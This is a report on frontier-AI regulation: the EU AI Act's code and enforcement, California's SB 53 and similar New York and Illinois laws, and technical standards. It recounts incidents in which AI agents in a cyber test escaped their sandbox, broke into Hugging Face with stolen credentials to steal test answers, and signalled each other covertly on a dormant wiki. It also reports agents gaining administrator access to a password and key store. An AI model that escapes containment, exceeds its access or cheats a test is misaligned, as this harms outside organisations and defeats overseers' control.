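The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Three working groups with nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter. The nine included Yoshua Bengio, former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, and Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor who works on model evaluations. A fourth group handled transparency and copyright. Campos counts four drafts over about ten months and more than ten workshops with model providers.

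Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access. Civil society groups also objected when the third draft, in March 2025, left companies to decide whether to consider risks such as discrimination. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process that month because the draft did nothing to protect access to reliable information.

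The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused. It had missed its own deadline of 2 May for the final code, and published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

Both sides had some influence on the code. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights are not on that list, but a company has to consider them when it looks for other systemic risks.

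### The safety and security chapter

A signatory has to write a safety framework, much as companies agreed to do in the Seoul commitments. For each model, it then has to identify the risks, analyse each one with evaluations and other evidence, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats these steps. The company sends the AI Office its framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on how it applied the framework to that model.

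Campos founded SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, and considers the code a major success. Some of the changes that Campos expects would address weaknesses SaferAI found in those frameworks.

- Companies used to choose their own risks, and some covered persuasion while others covered cyberattacks. They now have a common minimum.
- They have to write out scenarios of how harm could happen. Campos notes that without a scenario outsiders can hardly tell whether a threshold is sensible.
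- They have to estimate the risk that remains, at least as a range. A company might judge that there is a 1 to 10% chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people.
- They have to set measurable thresholds before they see the results.

The fourth commitment matters most when companies rewrite their own promises. A signatory may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Anthropic has dropped the firm promise to pause from its own policy, but it has signed the code, so it still has this commitment to the EU. It still decides what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify its criteria to a regulator that can ask for evidence and disagree.

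The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral, for instance, signed the entire code but had published no safety framework a year later. Outsiders can't tell whether it sent one privately to the AI Office or neglected its first commitment.

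### From "adequate" security to a sandbox

The duty to secure a model shows how the code turns a loose phrase into work for engineers.

1. Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.
2. The code's sixth commitment states the purpose. Throughout the model's life, the company has to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download.
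3. The company then has to name the attackers it is defending against. They have to include outsiders without a state behind them, as well as its own staff. Campos reads this as a demand that no such attacker be able to steal the weights.
4. An annex lists measures. The company encrypts unreleased weights, keeps a register of every device and location that holds them, and checks the background of employees who can reach them. It also runs models inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, so that a model cannot copy itself out.
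5. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to explain the change in its model report.

Defending against insiders is the expensive part, because the company has to assume that any employee might be working for a thief. According to Campos, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats covered by its own security standard about ten days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company said it had revised its view of the risk, but Campos suspects it had also found the work harder than expected. Under the code, a signatory cannot drop insiders from the list this way.

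Confidential reports also ease a problem with the 2023 White House pledge. Companies that signed it could defend their silence about how they secured model weights as a precaution against theft. With confidential reports, a company can describe its security measures to the AI Office without making them public.

### Who signed

More than two dozen companies have signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the full signatories. Google signed despite concerns about trade secrets and slower approvals. No large Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list.

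xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It therefore has to demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For a company that graders place near the bottom on safety, this was a surprising choice of chapter.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second claim has some basis. For example, the code requires outside evaluators in most cases, while the Act, as CSIS points out, does not mandate third-party evaluation. But the Act's wording is so broad that the AI Office could ask a non-signatory for much the same thing. Meta has avoided committing to specific measures, but it is also less sure what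 will satisfy the regulator.

### The powers of 2 August 2026

The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Christoph describes the Commission's enforcement powers as a sequence.

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information from any provider.
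2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model and even to source code.
3. It can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

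The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that, the fixed sum is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of 50 million euros could in theory owe nearly a third of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% ceiling at more than 9 billion euros.

The power to make a company's commitments legally binding may prove more useful than the fines. Before ordering measures, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter within a single proceeding, without new legislation. EU competition authorities settle many cases this way.

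The office may not have enough staff. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff from the 2027 budget. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. SaferAI and other groups still urged the Commission in July to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

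Without legal powers, the office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson promised that the EU would "ensure to receive" access, if needed, once those powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Three weeks before the powers took effect, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. OpenAI (2026) described the incident in a blog post on 21 July and updated the post the following week.

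OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet.

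The models used a large amount of computing power looking for a way out. They found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, got into its servers with stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took the solutions from a live database. OpenAI also found that the models had used accounts on four other services. It concluded that they had been "hyperfocused" on the narrow goal of cheating on the test.

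The incident probably involved more than one rogue agent. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that technical details presented at a security conference in August showed many running copies of the models sharing their methods with each other. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, and brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

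The code's security measures mainly protect the model from theft, so they address this case only partly, since no model weights were stolen as far as published accounts show. The second duty covers protecting other people from the model, and two of the code's four compulsory risks, loss of control and cyber offence, match what happened quite closely.

### What OpenAI had to report

Under the code, a company must send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. The deadline for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment is fifteen days. The report covers what happened, which model was involved, what harm resulted and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends further reports until it has resolved the incident.

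The reporting deadline therefore depends on when OpenAI knew. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* dates the escape to between 11 and 13 July. It cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face published its own account. According to OpenAI's blog post, its security team discovered the activity internally. Both could be true if the team saw something odd but didn't connect it with Hugging Face. If OpenAI became aware on 13 July, the first report was due by the 18th, three days before the blog post. If it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, it had somewhat longer.

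Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Most people found out that way, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI failed to report. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. Incident reports go to that office, and Article 55 doesn't require anyone to publish them or pass them on to MEPs. Benifei could therefore have learned of the events from the blog even if OpenAI had met every deadline. If Parliament wants to hear sooner, it needs a rule that covers the Commission as well as the companies.

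Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty applied. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released in Europe, so its provider had to secure it and report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch also consider this incident reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

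The second view seems stronger for this case, since Sol took part and the exemption covers only the period before release. It would be much weaker if the prototype had acted alone, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI has described the prototype as chiefly responsible. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could describe an attack on live servers, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape hardly fits. Article 55 weighs against the exemption, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Until a court reconciles the two provisions, a company whose unreleased model broke into a stranger's network could argue that it had nothing to report.

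Other incidents expose a different gap, because at present the company makes the first judgement on severity and can do so only for incidents it has noticed. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months, passing messages to one another in some 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived. The Next Web points out that nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the fifteen-day deadline clearly applied. In the same month, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must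 be to require a report.

### The first requests

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with the two companies by 31 July. The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers a document titled "Simple request for information", with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, found the request more complicated than its title suggests. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

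Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, explained the questions to Euractiv two days later, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that others had received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

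The security questions closely follow the code's sixth commitment. A developer that has not signed the code must also answer them if it receives them, so in practice the voluntary code is the template for questions asked under the binding law.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), these concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a recent Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the requests at a summit in Dublin matches the August questions, so these may be the same requests, with the companies now named. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under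 human direction’*, also reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents. A company could answer the questions and still argue in court that the Act does not apply.

On 12 October the Commission also published draft rules of procedure for cases involving AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms. Amendments to the Act in the summer of 2026, which also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, had put the Commission in charge of these systems. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, that certain investigative steps would restart that period, and that the total could not exceed ten years. Companies under investigation could see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the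 Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

The draft covers products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. It does not govern proceedings over the models themselves, so it would not determine how the Commission handles a breach of Article 55 like the one alleged in the Hugging Face case.

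## Company promises written into state law: California, New York and Illinois

The European code sets out in some detail what a safety framework must contain, but California leaves most of the contents to the companies. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

California's law has effects well beyond the state. The Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* argues that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for each state.

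### From a veto to a narrower law

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, first tried to regulate frontier developers in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS notes that it would also have put duties on auditors and on the companies that supply computing power. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

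Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), outlined an approach now known as "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check these disclosures.

The case for this approach starts from a dilemma that a California State Assembly analysis of July 2025 took from the International AI Safety Report. Rules based on little evidence may turn out to be useless, but a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. A law that mainly produces evidence appeals both to people who want to act now and to people who want to wait.

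Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into effect. An analysis for the California Legislature called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor", and the final amendments narrowed it further. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Legislators had added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 but, according to CSIS, removed it before the final vote.

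Anthropic supported SB 53. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose it but stressed that they wanted federal law to override state rules. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

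### Who has to do what

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

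| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise the tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the part outsiders played |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, comply with it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months |
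| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No further duty |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Say nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers or breaches | Provide an anonymous channel for reports |
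| Maximum civil penalty | None in this statute | $1 million per violation |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

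SB 53 requires a start-up with a frontier model to report incidents but sets no fine if it fails to, because the penalty clause mentions only large developers (last row of the table).

Companies may black out passages in the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of them.

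### How the law holds a company to its own words

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and risks from models its own staff use. The law contains no minimum threshold, required test or list of safeguards. If a company finds in testing that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, SB 53 does not forbid the release, provided that the company's framework allows it and the company discloses the result.

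A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. On the three scales, obligation is high, delegation is high because a prosecutor and a court apply the rule, and precision is up to the company.

Larkspur, a company invented for illustration, has revenues of $900 million a year and a frontier model nearly ready for sale. Its framework contains the sentence "Before each release, we will run a controlled trial to find out whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack." The trial takes six weeks and a rival is about to launch, so Larkspur's managers replace it with a set of written questions. They find nothing alarming and release the model, and nobody is ever harmed.

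Larkspur has still broken the law, because it failed to comply with its own framework. It must also publish a report summarising its tests at the time of the release. If Larkspur claims in the report that it followed its framework, it makes a false statement, which is probably a second violation. If it leaves out the testing, the report lacks a summary that the statute requires. Larkspur could avoid both problems with an honest report, but it would then be publicly admitting that it skipped the trial.

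Larkspur could have avoided all this by changing its promise first. SB 53 lets a company amend its framework for any reason, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, apparently counted from the change. Larkspur could therefore have dropped the trial from its framework on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and published the new version and its reasons weeks later, although leaving the old promise on its website until then might itself have misled people. A competitor whose framework promised only to "consider appropriate biological testing" could have released the same model after the same written questions without breaching its framework.

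Someone also has to find out that the trial was skipped. The biologist who was supposed to run it is well placed to report it, because SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, though not contractors doing the same job. An employee in sales who heard about the skipped trial would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

If the attorney general sued and won the maximum for one violation, Larkspur would pay $1 million, or about ten hours' revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would come to $27 million. A six-week lead over a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million, so the state fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company this size. The law depends a good deal on embarrassment, wary customers and the risk of other lawsuits.

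The comparison with the vaguer competitor points to what I'd call the design's main flaw, if a report could have opinions of its own.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a firm, testable promise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less or to change "will" to "may". It is too early to know how often the law has this effect. Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their wording in 2025, before the law took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, but its published reasons were mainly about competitors.

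The law makes it harder for developers to publish nothing. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, it faced only criticism. Today, a large developer that released a frontier model without reporting its tests would face a penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes reduced the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

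New York mainly adds a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, giving developers 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It leaves out whistleblower protection, as CSIS points out, so an engineer in New York who reports a skipped test has to rely on other laws for protection.

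New York, like California, dropped mandatory outside evaluation before its bill became law. An early version of the RAISE Act required it, but companies objected fiercely, and the signed law requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS described as recently approved in an analysis running to June 2026, does require third-party evaluation. In Illinois, Larkspur's managers could not have kept the decision to skip its trial entirely to themselves, because an outside evaluator would have been examining the company's work.

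None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down. CSIS took this as a sign that the idea had lost support since SB 1047.

### The first year

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had violated it by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" and argued that the relevant wording in its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and that its safety report for the model had clarified it.

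That defence raises a central question about the law, which is who decides what a company's promise means. OpenAI wrote the framework and explained its meaning in a document published with the model in question. No court has yet had to decide whether to accept such explanations. If courts do, a company can settle the meaning of its promise after it knows the test results. If they instead read the framework as an ordinary reader would, vague drafting becomes a risk for the company.

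The incident rules were a poor fit for OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Agents that break into a company's servers and copy test answers do not obviously meet any of these definitions.

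The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit cyberattacks, and it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply went unnoticed. A company's lawyer could therefore advise in good faith that the company did not have to report to California, even though hundreds of agents had got loose on the internet.

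California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

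The complaint accuses a company of breaking its own safety rules and misleading people about it, which is very close to what SB 53 forbids. Yet the complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, which have several advantages for the state.

| | SB 53 | The older laws in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | Must concern catastrophic risk or the framework; a good-faith exception applies | Any business statement likely to deceive; no intent needed |
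| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
| Court orders | The penalty clause provides for none | An injunction, an order to end the nuisance and repayment of gains |

The smaller penalty can add up, because a court may count many violations in one course of conduct. Penalties for 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum for one. Court orders probably matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which a fine under SB 53 would not do. SB 53 states that its duties add to those in other laws, so it does not prevent either remedy.

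OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models enter outside systems, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has testified to Congress about a common weakness among frontier developers, many of which rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

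Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by providing little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get a list of incidents, the public reports under SB 53 are unlikely to contain one.

Private plaintiffs have also sued. The class action over the Hugging Face breach relies on a state computer fraud law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a nonprofit's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. SB 53 is of limited use in such a case because only the attorney general can recover its penalties. A plaintiff could still cite a developer's failure to follow its published framework as evidence of carelessness, which would make the company's own promises a standard for judging negligence.

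Four nonprofits tried another legal route on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The unfair competition law lets plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute, sometimes even one that gives them no right to sue. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for campaign groups.

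In *Trust but Verify*, the fullest study of SB 53 so far, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the law is a "critical first step" because it generates evidence for later policy. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to increase the number of people who can evaluate models.

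The study's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report, has since moved to Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### From company promises to state standards

California has passed two laws to strengthen the "verify" half of the formula. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws address who counts as a qualified outsider, a question the White House accord left open.

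Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws and asked four experts to advise on what should come next. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced their recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations go much further than SB 53.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law, in force | Large developers publish frameworks and comply with them |
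| SB 813 | Signed into law | Framework for independent verification organisations |
| AB 1405 | Signed into law | Register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct |
| Baseline safety standards | Proposal | The state sets minimum rules for all AI companies |
| Compulsory outside testing | Proposal | Independent checks during training, development and deployment |
| Wider incident reporting | Proposal | Companies report more kinds of safety incident |
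| Emergency shutdown | Proposal | Companies prepare verified shutdown plans, and the state can order an immediate shutdown |
| Limits on self-improving AI | Proposal | The state can cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input |

The proposals largely accept the main objection to SB 53, that companies choose the test they must meet. Under a baseline standard, the state could require every covered developer to run a trial with novices, and Larkspur's competitor could no longer avoid one by promising less. Defenders of SB 53 can reply that officials in 2025 did not know enough to write such a standard, and that a year of published frameworks and incidents has helped them learn. This is fair, but much of what changed minds in 2026 came from blog posts, journalists and victims of the intrusions, and rather little came from reports filed under the law.

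The shutdown proposal also revives the most disputed part of SB 1047. The 2024 bill would have required developers to be able to switch off their models. The governor who vetoed it has now received a recommendation to let the state order a shutdown. A shutdown could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on a model, and it would not affect copies of weights that a developer had already published. A cap on self-improving AI is even harder to write, because AI already does much of the coding at leading laboratories and no clear line separates a useful assistant from a system that designs its successor.

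Newsom commissioned the proposals, but the legislature would have to turn them into law, and he leaves office in January 2027.

### One set of rules or fifty

Companies and the Trump administration object that state laws create a patchwork of different rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025. A developer that has to comply with fifty states' laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety staff.

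For frontier developers, the burden is still modest. The three state laws share the same core, so one good framework can meet much of what each requires. A company can report every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline and hire the evaluator that Illinois requires. SB 53 also stops Californian cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. The objection would be much stronger if the three states each set their own baseline tests, because a developer might then have to run three different trials to answer the same question about biological weapons.

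A single federal law would solve this, but the federal government has so far put more effort into removing state rules than into replacing them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome rules. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws.

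Federal pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, normally needs an act of Congress or a valid regulation under one. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force can ask judges to strike down a state law, for instance because it conflicts with existing federal law or unduly burdens trade between states. Companies have to comply with the law until a court agrees.

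SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Brookings describes this deference as covering comparable standards generally, even those in the EU AI Act, but the text covers only federal rules on incident reporting.

The case for federal control is strong in principle because frontier models are sold nationwide, some of the risks concern national security, and a state emergency office has no access to classified intelligence about those risks. CSIS accepts the aim of a national law but argues that Congress should build on what the states have tried. If Congress adopted the common core of the three laws, developers would have one set of duties and the public would lose little. If it overrode the states and left only the White House accord, Larkspur could skip its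 trial without facing a fine, whether or not it disclosed that it had done so.

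## Technical standards that laws refer to

California lets each developer choose the tests in its safety framework. Legislators who want the same test for every developer, but lack the engineers to design it, can refer to a technical standard. A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on how to make, measure or manage something, such as screw threads or a company's computer security.

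Many of the best-known AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards institutes send experts, many of them company employees, and each institute has a vote. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes its own guidance but cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. Legislators have many standards to choose from; Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects.

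### Three ways to refer to a standard

Suppose a committee publishes a standard for testing whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, which specifies the tasks and the minimum number of volunteers. A law could use the standard in three ways.

- With incorporation by reference, the statute orders developers to run the test. The standard becomes part of the law, and a developer that uses another method breaks the law even if its method is better.
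- With a safe harbour, the statute demands something looser, such as reasonable care, and protects developers that followed the standard. A developer may use another method but then has to defend it.
- With a presumption of conformity, which the EU uses, a product that meets a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show why. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal.

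The presumption helps a company from the time it prepares a product for sale, but a safe harbour usually helps only after a prosecutor has accused the company.

Some state laws, including ones passed in Texas and Colorado, refer to the newest version of NIST documents, which lets NIST change what a law rewards without a vote in the state legislature. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main AI framework. A notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) confirms that a revision is in progress. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, so a federal edit to the framework could have changed the guidance that companies there had to consider.

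### The NIST framework

NIST's framework is free and voluntary, and it divides AI risk management into four functions. Larkspur, the fictional developer from the skipped-trial example, could apply them to biological risk as follows.

1. Govern: managers decide who runs the tests and who can stop a release.
2. Map: staff work out who will use the model and how it might help an attacker.
3. Measure: testers run the trial and record the result, including how uncertain it is.
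4. Manage: the company decides whether to go ahead, adds safeguards and watches for misuse after release.

JD Supra's *Preparing for the Colorado AI Law* counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories within the functions. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, paraphrases the first subcategory, GOVERN 1.1, as understanding, managing and documenting an organisation's legal requirements for AI. To meet this, a frontier developer would probably produce a register of laws, with a row for each of the incident-reporting deadlines in California, New York and the European code. Each row would name the employee who sends the report and give the date when a lawyer last checked the rule.

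The framework is useful, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation decides how much to tolerate, so a developer could complete all 72 items and still release a model that gives real help with a weapon. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, lists chemical and biological weapons among its risks but sets no limit for them either.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work and contains little about how any particular model should behave. Unlike with NIST's framework, an organisation can be certified against it. To do this, a company hires an outside body whose auditors read its documents, interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

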